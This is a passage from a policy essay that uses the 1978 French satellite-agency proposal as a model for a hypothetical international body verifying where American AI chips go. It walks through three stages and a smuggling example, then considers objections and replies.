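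Finally, the monitored countries could demand to see the data. In 1978 most of the pressure for access came from governments that had no satellites, and the countries being photographed had little to bargain with. A government with data centres on its soil has more. Malaysia could let the software send data abroad only if it gets access to the records of chips in Malaysia. Huizenga's text allowed for something like this, because it directed the Commerce Department to be flexible where countries have laws on privacy or on keeping data at home. Each country might see only its own records, which would leave many separate arrangements with Washington and no common body. But a foreign government would at least have a right to some of the data, which France never obtained for anyone.

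### A three-stage plan for chip data

A plan for chips modelled on the French proposal would also have three stages. The "chip centre" in the table is hypothetical and would be open to all countries.

| Stage | Satellite agency | Chip centre | Who could stop the chip centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interprets borrowed photographs | Analyses borrowed licence records and location checks | United States, chip designers |
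| 2 | Receives pictures from others' satellites | Sends signals to the chips from its own servers | United States, chip designers, chip owners |
| 3 | Flies its own satellites | Puts its own devices or inspectors into data centres | All of these, and the host country |

Suppose that companies in country C have bought 40,000 advanced American chips under licence. Location software runs on 25,000 of them. Of these, 24,000 send responses from inside C and the other 1,000 send none. The remaining 15,000 chips have no location software, so nobody can check them, and American intelligence agencies believe that smugglers have taken 3,000 of these to country D. Both C and D are members of the centre.

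In stage 1, Washington could give the centre the licence total and the results of the checks at little risk. The centre would report that 24,000 chips were where they should be and that it could not account for 16,000, or 40 per cent. It could not distinguish the 3,000 smuggled chips from the 13,000 probably still in C. Washington could supply the missing fact but would have good reason to refuse, since D could use its seat at the centre to look for the informant. C might also ask how many chips the United States had at home. If the final law resembles Huizenga's amendment, the American record would not include them, and Washington could refuse to compile a new one for a body that included its rivals, which would leave the centre monitoring every country except the one with the most AI chips.

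Stage 2 would be cheap, because a few ordinary servers near C would do the work that France had planned for ten receiving stations. The centre would get the chips' responses directly, so Washington could no longer select which ones it received. But the chip designer would have to let the chips respond to the centre's servers and hand over the list of public keys needed to tell genuine responses from forged ones. The US government could forbid this, and probably would if the centre's members included China, because the responses would show how much computing power American allies had and roughly where. C's companies could also block the signals. Even if everyone agreed, the centre would learn nothing about the 15,000 chips without the software.

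The French plan would have made the agency more independent at each stage, and once it had its own satellites it could have photographed D without Washington's approval. The chip centre would become more dependent, because it can't see inside a data centre from orbit and would have to put its own equipment in the chips or the building. A designer would have to build a jointly approved device into new chips, or D would have to admit inspectors to the rooms where the 3,000 chips might be. The United States could refuse to allow the device in chips for its own companies or inspectors in its own data centres. D could also refuse inspectors, as state B could have refused to let the satellite agency investigate its tanks.

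An owner could therefore stop the plan at any stage, and would have stronger reasons to do so later on. A centre could probably start with country totals and the results of signal checks, which would reveal little. It would fail as soon as its members needed to settle an accusation, because that would require the intelligence Washington was least willing to share.

### What supporters of joint verification could reply

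A supporter could reply that this example assumes the present policy of denial, and that a treaty would change what each government wants. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, Washington would need evidence about Chinese data centres, including those that use Chinese chips, which its export records could not provide. In return, it would have to let others inspect American data centres, much as the test-ban network works because countries need readings from each other's territory. This is the best reply, and it fits the later cases, in which shared monitoring between rivals lasted only where a specific agreement required it. But no such treaty exists, and the two governments might verify one between themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, and exclude everyone else.

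The centre might also need only a count of chips for each country, or a yes or no for each data centre, instead of the full record, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of photographs. Chips that enforce jointly agreed rules would go further, because governments could inspect the design before use and would not have to trust whoever ran the database. This would answer the objection about sources and methods quite well, but the better hardware is still years away, and it would not help with the 15,000 older chips that lack any such device.

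Companies may also break the government's monopoly, as they did with satellite images, but only for the chips they design. France could sell SPOT pictures because it owned the satellite and made its own rules. A chip designer in China or Europe could offer a location service too, but it could not locate Nvidia's chips, because their secret keys belong to Nvidia's system. Competition would give the centre more kinds of chip to monitor, but not a second source of data on American chips.

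Rehman's argument for starting the record now still holds despite most of these difficulties. If nobody records where chips go in 2027, it will be very hard for inspectors to reconstruct the list after a treaty in 2032, and a complete record would help the United States catch smugglers in the meantime. But Washington might still keep the record to itself, as it did with its old satellite photographs.
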